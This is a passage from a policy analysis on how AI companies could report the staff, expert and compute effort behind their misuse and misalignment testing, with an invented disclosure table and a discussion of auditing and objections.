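| Company B's spending | $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Company B's tokens | 50 billion | 50 billion | 50 billion |

Company A quadrupled the number of tokens it used for testing while spending the same amount, and Company B used the same number of tokens while spending three-quarters less. Measuring only spending would therefore misstate how much each company's testing had changed.

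Economists correct for falling prices by valuing every year's output at one year's prices. At Year 1 prices, Company A's Year 3 compute would be worth $400,000 and Company B's $100,000. But the product changes as well as the price. A new model might write five times as many tokens on each task because it reasons for longer, so a company's token count would rise fivefold even if it ran the same tests the same number of times.

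Falling prices matter much less when comparing spending on misuse and misalignment testing within one system card, because the company paid for both at about the same time. The comparison could still be misleading if one team mostly used a cheap model and the other mostly used an expensive one.

#### Work that uses almost no compute

Compute reflects the effort behind long automated tests well, but it is a very poor measure of conversations with people. Anthropic's survey of four researchers about Claude Opus 4 took them more than eight hours but used almost no compute, apart from their trials of the model. An interview with a virologist about a model's answers might use no compute and still be the most informative part of a biology evaluation.

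Suppose a company's biology testing takes 1,000 expert hours and 1,000 GPU hours, while its misalignment testing takes 100 expert hours and 99,000 GPU hours. Misalignment receives 99% of the compute but 9% of the expert hours. Both percentages are accurate, but the company could give very different impressions of its testing depending on which one it published.

Measuring effort by compute favours whatever testing a company has managed to automate, which can change from one model to the next. This is not always misalignment testing. The largest compute figure OpenAI gave for GPT-5.6 was for jailbreaks, which are a misuse problem.

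### What rules and proposals ask evaluators to report

*Audit Cards*, the proposal by Staufer and colleagues for describing the context of an evaluation, has the most detailed list of questions about resources. The checklist covers how much compute the evaluators had, how long the evaluation took, how many people worked on it and how much of their time they gave. It also covers which tools they had, whether they could complete all their planned work, and which resource limits reduced the evaluation's scope or depth.

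Input measures don't show whether the effort was enough, since 500 hours may be plenty for one test and far too little for another. The last two questions would help with this, because an evaluator who planned ten studies and had time for six could say so. But most of the questions allow an answer in words, and Staufer and colleagues call the checklist a flexible guide, not a rigid requirement. An evaluator could reasonably answer "two engineers for several weeks", which a reader couldn't add to figures from other evaluations.

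Staufer and colleagues designed the checklist for a single audit. A system card may cover dozens of evaluations by several teams, and answering every question for each would take a lot of time. The researchers recognise this burden and note that many evaluators already have too few resources. A company could save time by reporting totals for each domain instead of each test.

Current practice falls well short of the proposal. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven gave any information about resources, and all seven received the lower of two possible marks for it. The EU's rules and the International AI Safety Report, an expert panel's review of the evidence, were the only governance frameworks that called for this information. None of the six company policies in the study did.

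Staufer and colleagues included the EU's rules because the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, from March 2025, asked companies to describe the resources involved in their evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office. The final code covers evaluation teams' time, staff and compute in Appendix 3.4. Such provisions can improve testing without helping outsiders measure it, because a report to the AI Office need not be public.

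Some of the experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* described a conflict between careful evaluation and commercial pressure to release models quickly, and several evaluators wanted guidance on how long an evaluation should take. Staufer and colleagues argue that if evaluators reported how long they spent, the field could develop standards from experience. Such standards would also make very short evaluations easier to notice.

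### A minimal disclosure table

A company could report the main inputs in one small table. The one below is an illustration with invented numbers, not an existing standard. "Building" covers work the company can reuse for later models, and "running" covers work on the current model. The last domain covers shared work, such as software that runs every test.

| Domain | Staff hours: building | Staff hours: running | Expert hours: building | Expert hours: running | GPU hours: building | GPU hours: running |
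|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 600 | 300 | 400 | 900 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Cyber | 700 | 400 | 100 | 200 | 3,000 | 35,000 |
| Misalignment | 1,300 | 1,200 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Shared | 1,500 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 4,100 | 2,200 | 600 | 1,300 | 21,500 | 128,500 |

Misuse testing takes 2,000 staff hours, 1,600 expert hours and 40,000 GPU hours across biology, chemistry and cyber combined. Misalignment testing takes 2,500 staff hours, 300 expert hours and 100,000 GPU hours. Misalignment testing uses more staff time and compute, but misuse testing uses more than five times as many expert hours, so a reader who saw only one of the three measures would miss part of the difference.

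Separating the hours spent building tests from the hours spent running them matters most when the next model arrives. If the company reruns every test unchanged, it needs only the 2,200 staff hours in the "running" column. That is 65% less than the original total of 6,300, although the new model faces the same tests as the old one. With a single column for staff hours, this would look like a severe cut in testing.

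The 1,800 shared staff hours are more than three times the 500-hour gap between misuse and misalignment. They have their own row so that readers can try different ways of dividing them.

The company should note which models and dates the table covers, what it counts as testing, and whether staff recorded their hours at the time or estimated them later. It should also name the chip it used to convert GPU hours. If exact figures are commercially sensitive, rounded ones would do. Rounding to the nearest 500 hours would hide some details of the smaller programmes but still show a six-to-one difference.

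A table of this kind would keep a randomised trial and a set of multiple-choice questions from counting equally just because each has one heading. The list of evaluations would still be needed, because the table can't show whether the company tested for a particular danger or what it found.

### Objections to measuring inputs

Counting hours seems to give slower teams more credit. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, it found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, and OpenAI reports that the institute often developed them within hours. A less skilled team could have spent months and found nothing, but it would have recorded far more hours.

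Hours correctly measure effort even when a team is slow, because the slower team did put in more work. Slowness would be a serious objection if hours were used to grade the testing. If readers, regulators or graders started to treat more hours as better testing, companies would have a reason to add hours that achieve nothing. Publishing results next to the hours would reduce this risk. Slowness also matters less in comparisons between domains at one company, because an inefficient company may be inefficient at both kinds of testing, which would affect the comparison less.

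A different problem is that automation can reduce staff time without reducing testing. Suppose people spend 2,000 hours attacking one model. For the next model, an AI system makes the same attacks while people supervise it for 100 hours. Staff time falls by 95%, but the second model gets as much testing as the first.

Reporting compute alongside staff time largely solves this problem, because automation that reduces staff time would increase compute. The compute figure has to include the models that write the attacks and judge the responses, as well as the model being tested. It would still miss some automated work. If engineers use an AI assistant to write the tests, for example, that compute will probably be counted under the company's general use of AI.

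Staff hours and GPU hours can't be added together without a price for each. If an hour of staff time costs $100, OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours would be worth 7,000 staff hours at $1 per GPU hour, or about four years of one person's work, and 21,000 staff hours at $3, or about twelve years.

But if one domain received more staff time, more expert time and more compute than another, it received more effort whatever the prices. When one domain is higher on some measures and lower on others, readers can check whether the order depends on the prices they assume. In the invented table, suppose staff cost $100 an hour and outside experts $150. At $1 per GPU hour, misuse testing costs $480,000 and misalignment testing $395,000, not counting shared work. At $3, they cost $560,000 and $595,000. The order changes at about $2.42. If GPU hours plausibly cost between $1 and $3, readers can't tell from the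 table which domain received more effort, but they can tell that the two were fairly close.

Companies could also change the figures by relabelling work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors its internal coding agents with a leading reasoning model set to maximum effort. The model reviews the agents' conversations for actions that go against the user's intentions or break the company's security rules. OpenAI could reasonably call this misalignment testing, security monitoring or part of running the agents. If the system uses a lot of compute, the choice of label could change misalignment testing's share of compute more than any new evaluation would.

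Clear definitions would limit relabelling. A company could report work done before release separately from monitoring afterwards, and when it changed a definition, publish one year's figures under both the old and the new one. Readers could also compare the hours with the evaluations in the card. If the hours on misalignment doubled and the list of tests stayed the same, they could ask the company why. Relabelling affects counts of pages and entries too, but it is easier to hide in a total of hours, because readers can look at the pages and entries a company has put under a heading.

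The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot check the figures. Staufer and colleagues accept that better reporting does not solve this problem. They point out that other fields deal with false statements through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action, and that a company has to make an explicit claim before anyone can test it. A published figure of 2,500 hours is much easier to disprove than a claim of "extensive testing".

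Auditors with access to internal records could check these figures. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of auditing. At the second, auditors would work for at least several months, interviewing staff, seeing compute records, examining samples of testing logs and repeating some of the company's internal evaluations. An auditor could then ask a team's members how they had spent their time, compare their answers with the logs, and check a claim of 100,000 GPU hours against the allocation records.

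Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at this level might cost $1 million or more. The invented testing programme above would cost about $1,065,000 in total at the lower compute price, so an audit only to confirm its hours would be hard to justify. Checking the hours makes more sense as part of a broader audit of the company's safety practices, where the auditors would already have the records.

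Brundage and colleagues say that tracking a company's compute accurately is technically difficult, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about it on trust. At the second level, auditors would also have to assume that the parts of the company they sampled were typical and that nobody was actively deceiving them. If a company refused without a good reason to show its records, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

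Outside experts' time is easier to verify, because the experts know how long they worked. SecureBio itself stated that it had four days with GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than agreed. Other testers could publish their hours too if their contracts allowed it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release results are covered by a confidentiality agreement or need OpenAI's approval. It could exempt the number of hours from those terms without revealing anything about the model.
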